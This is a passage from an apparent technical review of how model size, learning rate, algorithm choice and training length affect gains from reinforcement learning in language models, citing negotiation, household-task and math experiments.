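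Li and colleagues suggest that the small model explored more widely early on, while the large one settled too soon on strategies that already worked. This conjecture would also need to explain why the large model fell behind under GRPO but not under the other two algorithms. The 7-billion-parameter model's GRPO results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across three training runs. Small models may learn household tasks better, but the table is stronger evidence that the choice of algorithm can change how model sizes compare.

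### Learning rates and longer training

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, can also change the comparison. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four Gemma 4 models to negotiate contracts as sellers with a simulated buyer. The reward depended on how favorable the final terms were to the seller, with a penalty for reaching no deal. They then compared each trained seller with its untrained version in the same 1,152 negotiations, against two buyer models that it had not faced in training. Scores can range from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract.

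| Model size | Gain at the standard rate | Gain at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | +0.063 | about +0.076 |
| 31B | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the gain rises steadily with model size, and the smallest model seems unable to learn the task. At the higher rate, with about half as many updates, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gains the most. Larger models score higher at negotiation both before RL and after it at either rate, but the apparent link between size and improvement depends heavily on the learning rate.

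The study has its own confounds. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each combination of size and rate only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones. Over the full runs at the standard rate, the largest model also used 6 to 13 times as much training compute as the smallest.

Their result still matters for the comparison of Qwen2.5 models, because Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Using one rate keeps the procedure uniform, but it may suit some sizes better than others. If it was too low for the small Qwen models, part of the rise in k(N) would be due to the learning rate. Tuning the rate separately for each size would show whether this happened. Zheng and colleagues came closer to that in their games by fitting the best learning rate and batch size for each compute budget before they compared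 model sizes.

Small models may also need longer training than they get in a scaling study. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on math using GRPO with fixed settings. The first model's average score across nine benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% over 4,380 updates, and the second's rose from 56.7% to 64.3% over 3,440. Each run took about 15 days on 32 GPUs, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours.

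A gain of 17 points is more than twice what the S-curve of Tan and colleagues predicts for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with unlimited training. The two figures come from different tests, and He and colleagues allowed answers of up to about 15,000 tokens, while Tan and colleagues allowed only 4,096. Before RL, their models had also learned from solutions written by larger models. Still, the comparison suggests that the low ceiling in the Qwen2.5 fits is specific to particular models and conditions, and is not a limit for all models of that size. The two JustRL models have the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by 19 points before RL and by more than 9 points after it.

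He and colleagues did not train a larger model in the same way, so their runs cannot show how much more it would have improved with the same compute.
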